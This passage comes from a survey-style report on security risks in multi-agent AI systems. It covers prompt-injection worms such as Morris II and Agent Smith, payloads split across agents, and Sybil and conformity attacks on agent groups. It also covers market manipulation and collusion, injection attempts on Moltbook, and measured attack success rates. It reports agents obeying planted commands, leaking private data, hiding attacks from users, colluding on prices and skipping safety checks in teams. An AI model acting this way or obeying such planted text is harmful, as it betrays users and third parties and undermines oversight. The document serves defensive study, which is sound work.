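Planted text can spread further if it includes an instruction for each agent to repeat it. Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023, using a simulated email account. An incoming email contained an instruction to send the same email to all the user's contacts, and the assistant did so.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, developed this into Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targets email assistants that store every message and retrieve relevant ones when they draft a new email. The malicious email contains a passage $j$ that gets the model to obey, an instruction $r$ to copy the whole prompt, and an instruction $m$ to do something harmful. If $G$ is the model and $\|$ joins pieces of text, the prompt works when

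$$G(\text{pre}_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, \text{suf}_1) \rightarrow \text{pre}_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p \,\|\, \text{suf}_2$$

Here "pre" and "suf" are harmless text before and after the prompt, and $p$ is the result of the harmful instruction, in this case private details from the user's other emails. The draft now contains the whole prompt. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can start again. The private details go to whoever the user was writing to, not to the attacker, because the prompt cannot change the address.

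Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on their own assistant, which ran Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the copied prompt and private details, and so would pass the worm on. The worm's spread depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved the email containing it. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm's email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with generic praise.

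The researchers also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees' assistants. It copied itself and collected private details more than 90% of the time until the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. The researchers always supplied the worm to the assistant, so this test measures how well the worm survives copying but not how often an assistant would retrieve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's copying had fallen to 64% by the last step.

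The paper calls this a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the user doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistant must store, retrieve and process the email automatically. It adds that the study shows that such a worm is feasible but not that one has spread through public email. The copied prompt is visible in the draft, so a user who read it before sending the email could stop the worm.

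Lee and Tiwari studied self-copying prompts inside a single application, where one agent reads a document and passes its work along a line of others. They compared a prompt that copies itself with one that only tells the first agent what to say to the second. When all the agents shared one message history, the self-copying prompt usually worked better. But for data theft involving more than three agents, the simpler prompt did about 8.5% better, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task it could fail at.

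When agents saw only part of the history, the simpler prompt rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying prompt spread further, but its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared history, because a single agent that fails to copy the prompt stops it from spreading. If each of five agents had a 90% chance of passing on the prompt, it would get through all five only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

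In these tests, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the less capable GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o recognised and ignored them more often. GPT-3.5 tended to garble the attack prompt or fail to act on it, whereas GPT-4o copied it accurately and carried out the instructions.

Later worms have targeted other kinds of agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists AgentHopper, a December 2025 worm aimed at AI coding assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads through files that agents save and later reread. The worm passed between different agent frameworks in chains of three steps. Its wording was designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing, which would probably stop a worm that needs exact copying.

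### An image that spreads through agents' memories

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an attack through images instead of text. They simulated agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads both images and text. Each agent kept an album of the last ten images it had seen. In every round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved a copy of the image.

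The attacker computes small changes to an image so that agents will choose it whatever they plan to discuss and will produce a particular harmful text when they see it. The attacker then puts the image in one agent's album. This poisons only that agent's memory at first, but every conversation can carry the image into another agent's album.

Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that hold the image in round $t$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an infected asking agent infects an uninfected partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent loses the image during a round. The share then changes at the rate

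$$\frac{dc_t}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, c_t (1 - c_t)}{2} - \gamma\, c_t$$

A new infection requires the asking agent to be infected, which has probability $c_t$, and its partner to be uninfected, which has probability $1 - c_t$. The 2 appears because only half the agents ask questions. The last term accounts for agents that lose the image. If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the infected share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few agents were infected at the start. Otherwise the infection dies out.

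For example, if $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the image ends up in 75% of albums. If agents cleared their albums often enough to raise $\gamma$ to 0.5, the number of infected agents would shrink by at least 10% a round. A defence can therefore work by making agents recover fast enough, even if it does not prevent every infection.

Without such a defence, the number of infected agents grows quickly. If each one infects one new agent per round and none recovers, the number doubles every round, so a single infected agent leads to $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, after 20 rounds. Growth is slower in Gu and colleagues' simulation because only the agents asking questions pass the image on. About half of the infected agents ask in any round, so the number infected grows by at most about 50% per round. At that rate, going from one infected agent to a million would take about 34 rounds, and the actual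 spread would take longer because uninfected partners become scarce.

Gu and colleagues report that nearly all of a million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. But they started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. Starting from one agent would have taken about 17 more rounds.

When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 a list of 574 harmful strings directly, it responded harmfully to only 28, and they chose their targets from the rest. Written instructions to spread harmful content did not infect any agents, whether the researchers supplied them as text or inside an image, so the attack needed the computed changes to the image. A population split between LLaVA-1.5 and a second model was also vulnerable once the researchers had tuned the image to both.

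Shorter memories slowed the infection. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the infected share in round 16 from 78% to 54%, but the share still reached 90% about seven rounds later.

Lee and Tiwari found that the spread of a text prompt also depended on memory. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs and recalled their three highest-ranked memories. The prompt included an instruction for the model that rates memories to give the prompt the top score, which raised its average importance from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. It then reached every agent in about 5 turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. Without that instruction, agents stopped recalling the prompt and the infection died out after about 3 turns.

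Both simulations paired agents at random, but most working systems have fixed roles and fewer connections. The equation is therefore more useful for showing what stops an infection than for predicting how fast one would spread through a company.

### Payloads split among several agents

An attacker can also split a harmful message into pieces that each look harmless. Franklin and colleagues call this a compositional fragment trap and count it among the more theoretical threats.

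Suppose three agents each summarise one document for an orchestrator. One document states that changes to supplier accounts follow procedure 12. Another defines procedure 12 as using the account number in the latest notice. The third is a notice with the attacker's account number. A filter that checks the documents one by one finds no instruction to pay anyone, but the orchestrator combines the summaries and pays the attacker.

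Lee and Tiwari demonstrated a related attack in which the agents passed on the whole prompt and divided only the work. One agent read the infected document, a second copied customer records from a database into the message, and a third wrote code to send the records out. No agent had the tools to complete the theft alone.

### Does structure dampen or amplify a deception?

When information passes through several agents, a deception has more chances to spread, but other agents also have more chances to outweigh it. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested both possibilities on agents that decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. The tests used the shares of four companies and Bitcoin over the first quarter of 2026, which came after the models' training data ended.

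The study has two types of attacker. A data attacker can only plant false news or hidden commands in the web content the agents read. The other has compromised one agent and can change its prompt. An attack succeeds if it changes the final decision to the one the attacker wants. Days when the system would have made that decision anyway are not counted.

In a full trading team running on GPT-4.1, planting false news in 10% of articles succeeded about 20% of the time, and planting commands in social media posts succeeded 24% to 30% of the time. Compromising a researcher who argued for or against a trade succeeded 42% to 53% of the time. Overriding the risk manager's controls succeeded 95.5% of the time for sales and 98.9% for purchases. The risk manager makes the final decision, so no later agent could correct it. The attacks differed in method as well as target, so the figures can't be used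 to rank the roles by vulnerability.

Na and colleagues then tested the same three analysts in four arrangements to isolate the effect of structure, attacking one analyst at a time. The table shows the attack success rates on GPT-4.1.

| Attack and desired decision | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then combine | Chain | One agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
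| Commands in posts, sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Changed goal, sell | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| False news, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Commands in posts, buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Changed goal, buy | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

Voting stopped almost all the attacks that aimed for a sale, because the two honest analysts outvoted the misled one. It was much less effective against false news and planted commands that aimed for a purchase. On 44.6% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the attacker needed to mislead only one other analyst to get a majority. When the researchers attacked two of the three analysts, the success rate of these attacks rose to 68.7%. An attacker with many false identities could gain the same advantage without misleading any of the analysts.

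Na and colleagues summarise the expected effect of structure with a score,

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1}{1+k}\,(1-p)$$

where $k$ is the number of extra stages that combine or revise the reports, and $p$ is 1 if the agents vote and 0 if they do not. A higher score means that more of the deception should survive. The score assumes that each stage dilutes a false report and that honest voters agree. It correlated strongly with average success across the four structures (0.85 for GPT-4.1), but that is only four points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across individual runs the correlation was just 0.18.

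Revision can also amplify a deception. On the model Qwen3-235B, false news meant to prompt a sale succeeded 29.0% of the time when analysts revised their reports after reading one another's, compared with 16.7% when one agent combined the original reports. Na and colleagues think the honest analysts adopted the false story instead of weakening its influence. On GPT-4.1, the same revision step reduced the attack's success.

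All four structures still did better than a single agent with the same information. On GPT-4.1, attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the teams. On Qwen, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the teams. These averages may overstate the teams' advantage because they include the changed-goal attack, which presumably corrupts all of a single-agent system but only a third of the analysts in a team. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that adding agents always makes a system easier to deceive.

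The number of decisions an attack changed poorly predicted how much money it lost. Overriding the risk manager changed nearly every decision, but the typical change had no effect on the portfolio's final value. Without an attack, the voting system earned the most, returning 12.3 percentage points more than holding the assets, but it lost almost all of that advantage when attackers planted false news or commands.

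### Do agents check one another's work?

A team can catch a deception only if some agent looks for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents check less when they work in teams. Its tests had no attacker and used only Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

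The researchers compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is.

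Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Each coder tended to keep to its own part of the program. An attacker might exploit this by planting a flaw that falls between two agents' jobs, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that.

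Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective approach was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. With this approach, the sepsis teams did as well as the single agent with every model. A reviewer seems to help mainly when it is responsible for the final result and can change it.

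Changes to the system's design can also help against deliberate attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes for planting instructions in a six-agent system. Four changes to its architecture reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### Tracing the source

Connected agents also make it harder to find out why an attack succeeded. The payment agent's log shows an order from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's log shows a report from the mail-reading agent. Only the mail-reading agent's log contains the outsider's email, and its wording may not match the order's. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn that a person approving actions may face the same problem, because no single screen shows the complete sequence of tool calls across agents. Their list of threats comes from a generative AI model and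 expert review, not from experiments, but the CrewAI runs show how easily a warning can get lost between two agents.

| | Single model | One agent | Connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The prompt or an altered input | Anything the agent reads, including tool descriptions and memories | Anything any of the agents reads, and every message between them |
| Effect | A wrong output | A wrong action, within that agent's permissions | Wrong actions that can combine several agents' permissions |
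| Persistence | Usually ends with the conversation | Can last in the agent's memory or files | Can last in several memories and return from one agent after another has deleted it |
| Traceability | The input and output are side by side | One log can show the whole sequence, though the cause may be months old | The evidence is spread over several logs, and paraphrasing can hide the original text |

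## Manipulating group decisions and markets of agents

An attacker can sometimes change what a group of agents does without taking over any of them. If the group decides by vote, the attacker can add voters. If its members all watch the same price or news feed, the attacker can plant false information in it. In both cases, the honest agents still follow their instructions and reason normally from what they see.

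Some of the evidence for such attacks comes from language-model agents and some from older software. Several of the most alarming scenarios remain hypothetical.

| Attack | Shown with language-model agents | Shown with older software | Still hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identities in a group | Planted participants spread false answers in test discussions | Imaginary drivers misled navigation apps | Rigging an important vote among working agents |
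| One signal that moves many agents | Repeated runs of one model make similar errors | Trading programs amplified a large sale in 2010 | A planted report that sets off a sell-off |
| Collusion on prices | Simulated sellers drifted into high prices unprompted | Pricing programs learned to keep prices high | An outsider causing it on purpose |
| Deceiving a market | Fake credentials and planted commands diverted simulated purchases | False orders moved real prices | Large losses in a real market of agents |

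### Counting false identities

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many false identities to gain weight in a group. Douceur described the attack on computer networks in 2002. Franklin and colleagues cite later experiments on navigation apps, in which false reports from imaginary drivers steered real drivers towards a single bottleneck.

AI agents make false identities easier to create. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which new identities start with little weight and earn more only when established members approve their work. If each starts with weight $w$, $m$ false identities add at most about $mw$ in total weight. But an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, so the paper concludes that a reputation system also needs other protections, such as rate limits on new accounts.

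Suppose nine honest agents vote on which of two suppliers should get a contract. Five prefer supplier A and four prefer supplier B, and the attacker works for B. The attacker can tie the vote by casting one extra vote under a false identity, or win it 6–5 for B by using two false identities.

The attacker may need fewer if agents vote in turn and some copy whichever side is ahead. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the numbers of honest agents who prefer each supplier, $s$ the number of false identities, and $c$ the number of A's supporters who switch because they see B leading. B wins if

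$$h_B + c + s > h_A - c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > h_A - h_B - 2c$$

Each conforming agent changes the margin by two votes, because A loses one and B gains one. The table applies when the false identities vote first and the conforming agents vote next, while B is still ahead. The attacker needs at least one false identity to create that lead.

| Honest preferences (A–B) | False identities needed if nobody conforms | If one A supporter conforms | If two conform |
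|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7–2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9–0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Conformity also makes the attack harder to undo. In the 5–4 case, one false identity and one conforming agent give B a 6–4 win. If the organiser later deletes the false vote, B still wins 5–4 on honest votes.

### Do agents conform?

*MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested false identities in a debate, where agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The attack began with an ordinary prompt injection against one of four agents. That agent formatted its message to look like answers from two additional agents, both confidently giving the same wrong result. The other three agents changed their answers only because of what they read.

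The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.7% on one set of maths problems and from 86.7% to 46.7% on a set of logic questions. These figures probably overstate the effect of the false identities. Judging by the percentages, each set may have had as few as 15 questions, and the hijacked agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the group's two models. Without any attack, four agents on the weaker model averaged only about 60% on the maths problems, compared with 93% for the mixed group, so losing the best solver could explain much of the fall. When all the agents ran on the same Qwen model, the attack reduced accuracy on logic questions from 94% to 78%.

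Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Believed but Not Said*, without any hijacking. Ten agents spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as where a minor painter was born. In some runs, one or three of the ten belonged to the attacker and kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers also privately asked every honest agent for its answer.

Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged across six models, so the first attacker caused most of the increase. Having other honest agents in the group hardly helped. On a subset of questions, 39.3% of honest agents in the ten-agent group ended up wrong, compared with 45.6% when a single honest agent faced the attacker, and the difference was not statistically significant.

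With three attackers present, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Someone monitoring the discussion would therefore have underestimated the problem, and a secret ballot would not have solved it. Agents that still had the right answer openly rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody warned the honest agents or asked them to check facts, and most of the models were small or inexpensive. But even models that knew the answer could be swayed. Of two models that knew the same 85% of the facts beforehand, one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%, so the choice of model may matter more than the size of the group.

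### When similar agents react alike

An attacker who wants to move many agents at once can also change something they all watch. Suppose 100 delivery agents choose between two roads, and a trip takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each agent on the same road. With 50 agents on each road, every trip takes 20 minutes. The attacker then posts a false report that one road has closed, which moves $x$ agents to the other. The average trip now takes

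$$20 + 0.004x^2 \text{ minutes}$$

If 10 agents believe the report, the average rises to only 20.4 minutes, but if all 50 believe it, the average rises to 30 minutes. Five times as many believers cause 25 times as much delay, so a population of similar agents is much more exposed than a mixed one in which only some believe any given report. Franklin and colleagues call this a congestion trap. Another of their examples is an attractive source of information that draws so many agents at once that its server fails.

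There is good evidence that copies of a language model make similar mistakes. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a model repeatedly read invented documents and estimate an underlying quantity. The errors across readings had a correlation of 0.719. By the standard formula for correlated sources, any number of such readings is worth less than 1.4 independent ones. When Bara combined 32 reports on one document as if they were independent, the estimated range contained the true value only 26.3% of the time, down from 94.0% with a single report. An operator who runs many copies of one model to get a second opinion can accidentally create the effect of a Sybil attack.

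Shared errors become more dangerous when agents also react to one another. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a fabricated financial report could start a sell-off among trading agents, but nobody has demonstrated this with language models. Na and colleagues showed that false news can change a trading team's decisions, but they tested one team at a time on past prices, so no team's trades could prompt others to sell.

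### Lessons from older trading programs

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Franklin and colleagues describe how a large automated sell order set off rapid trading among programs, which passed the same holdings back and forth within moments. As prices fell, other programs withdrew, which left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further.

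A simple sum shows why such a market can look stable until it suddenly isn't. If each sale prompts other programs to make $r$ further sales on average, one initial sale leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

sales, provided $r$ is less than 1. With $r$ at 0.5 the total is 2, and with $r$ at 0.9 it is 10. If $r$ reaches 1, the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. An attacker would therefore achieve little in a calm market and a great deal in a nervous one.

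Unlike the seller in 2010, some traders have misled trading programs on purpose. In spoofing, a trader places large orders, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders' programs treat the orders as real supply or demand and adjust their prices, and the spoofer profits by trading in the opposite direction. In 2015 a US jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under a 2010 law against the practice. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. US authorities said that Sarao's false orders had contributed to the Flash Crash, although how much they mattered is disputed. Spoofing is the best real-world evidence that an attacker can profit from misleading automated traders without breaking into their software.

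Language-model agents differ from those programs in ways that could help attackers or defenders. They usually take seconds rather than milliseconds to act, which gives people and automatic safeguards more time to intervene, and they can consider whether a report is plausible. But a spoofer has to risk money, since someone may accept the false order, while a false article costs almost nothing to publish. Exchanges can also identify traders through their brokers and pause trading, and neither may be possible in an open network of agents.

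### Keeping prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices high instead of competing. They can do this without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 in the first week, but the rival then charges the competitive price for three weeks. The undercutter earns 15 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 33 over the four weeks, less than the 40 it would have earned by keeping the high price.

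Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that software can learn to collude by trial and error. Their simulated pricing programs exchanged no messages and received only their own profits as feedback, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. However, the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few real sellers could experiment for that long.

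Language models may learn to collude without that much practice. In simulations reported in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), seller agents drifted into sustained high prices although nobody had told them to collude. Warnings against collusion often did not stop it. No outsider was involved, so these results show that collusion can arise but not that an attacker can induce it.

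Franklin and colleagues suggest that an outsider might get sellers' agents to raise prices together by using a public signal, such as a manipulated index of demand or a pricing pattern on a large platform. Each agent could use the signal to decide when to raise its price, and the others would be likely to do the same. For this to work, the agents would all have to watch the signal and treat it as relevant to prices, and it would have to be frequent and reliable enough for them to coordinate on it. The sellers would also need to see one another's prices so that they could punish a price cut, and the attacker would need some way to profit, perhaps as one of the sellers.

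A market with many different sellers would be harder to coordinate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same price without communicating. It cites experiments by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

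Attackers can try simpler methods if they join a market as sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

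In the experiment, one business added manipulative text to its description. Three versions used persuasion (fake credentials, fake reviews and scare stories about competitors) and two contained planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although a strongly worded command had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and planted commands often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. The small models also paid it more when it falsely claimed credentials or popularity, even without planted commands.

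Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In most cases, the third offer was almost never chosen. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% in one of its tests. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell.

This conclusion depends on whether agents would pass up a better later offer. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If the offers were identical too, customers lost nothing by accepting the first one. A separate experiment suggests that the habit can harm customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet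 4. Bansal and colleagues think that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

A business could profit more from this bias by using false identities. If ten businesses reply equally fast and customers' agents always accept the first offer, each business wins about a tenth of the sales. A business that registers under ten names would have 10 of the 19 entries and win about 53% of the sales, without lying about its food or prices. Bansal and colleagues did not test this attack. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

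### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote, had more than 1.5 million registered agents by late February 2026. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious.

Much of that total has little to do with security. Posts classed as manipulative made up 12.88% of the sample, though 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were classed as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords, install untrusted skills or get agents to run harmful commands. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports a similar figure, 18.4%, but that is the share of posts that contained any instruction an agent might act on, harmless or not.

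A few accounts produced much of the harmful material. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in one minute. If the classifier flagged all of these, that operator wrote about 17% of the harmful posts in the sample. Some posts contained fake system instructions for agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. If this works, the attacker can use real agents instead of creating false identities. Moltbook later added a test to check that posters were agents, but people could still get past it.

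10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to, but not whether any of them obeyed. It is also unclear how many posters were agents, since people could publish through agent accounts. *Form Without Function* (2026) leaves open whether the site's many cryptocurrency posts influence real transactions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that some agents act on such instructions directly, but gives no rate. It cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours. It also describes a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could make a post hostile after an agent or its owner had checked it.

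## How often attacks succeed, in tests and in use

The 506 attempted injections on Moltbook are evidence that people try to hijack agents, but the count doesn't measure how often they succeed. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a specified test, and it can depend more on the test than on the model.

SuperAlign, a security vendor, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent wrote code with command-line tools, an automated attacker failed even after 200 tries. When the agent controlled a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1%. Success rates for the same model thus ranged from 0% to 78.6%. To interpret any of these figures, a reader needs to know what the agent was doing, how many tries the attacker had,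 what the attacker knew about the agent, and what the testers counted as a success.

### A public competition

The largest public test of this kind is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with support from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

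The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping software in 18, wrote code in 15, and controlled a computer through its screen in 8. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after the user had made a request and the agent had called some tools. One piece of outside content had a gap for the participant's text. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

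In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails and the participant wrote part of a marketing message. The participant's goal was to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The competition's organisers typically chose harmful actions like this one, which resembled the agent's real work.

An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful action in the agent's tool calls, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

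Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. Across all models, they succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on agents that controlled a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

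A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

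### How generous was the test?

Participants had far more information than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they had to cause and which tools the agent had already used. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn.

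That describes the access fairly but not the attackers, because the average includes beginners' failures and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same access would probably have succeeded against Opus more than 0.5% of the time. Participants also could not build up an attack over several turns.

The success rates were also lower because an attack had to be concealed to count. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its reply. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its reported success rate. Concealment matters because most users read only the final reply. But even if an agent admits that it paid a stranger, the user may not get the money back.

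The success rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

### Attacks that work on several models

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates can't be compared with the competition's, because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model. They do show that Gemini became more resistant to these attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

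Attacks that had succeeded against a strong model were much more likely to work on other models. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that an attacker who can compromise the most robust model can probably compromise all the others. An attacker with several texts that work against the most robust model probably could, but any single text would fail more than half the time against the most resistant of the other models. The sample of 44 is also small, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

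One especially versatile template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the planted text looked like a system setting. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 versions in the set, so a company that faces many attackers may be facing variations of one person's idea.

### Repeated attempts

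Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, this chance passes 50% when

$$k > \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.995} \approx 138.3$$

so an attacker would need 139 attempts. Sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

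Published success rates for repeated attempts are lower than this formula predicts. The figures for Opus 4.5 below are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other models are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan built the tests.

| Model | Success with one try | Number of tries | Success measured | Success if tries were independent |
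|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The gap arises because attempts on one scenario share the same agent, task and obstacles. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In 10 of them, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and in the other 90 no attempt can succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, as in the Arena. After 139 attempts on each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly have broken all 10 vulnerable scenarios, which is 10% of the total rather than the 50% calculated from the formula.

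The same thing happens whenever scenarios differ. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average across $n$ scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

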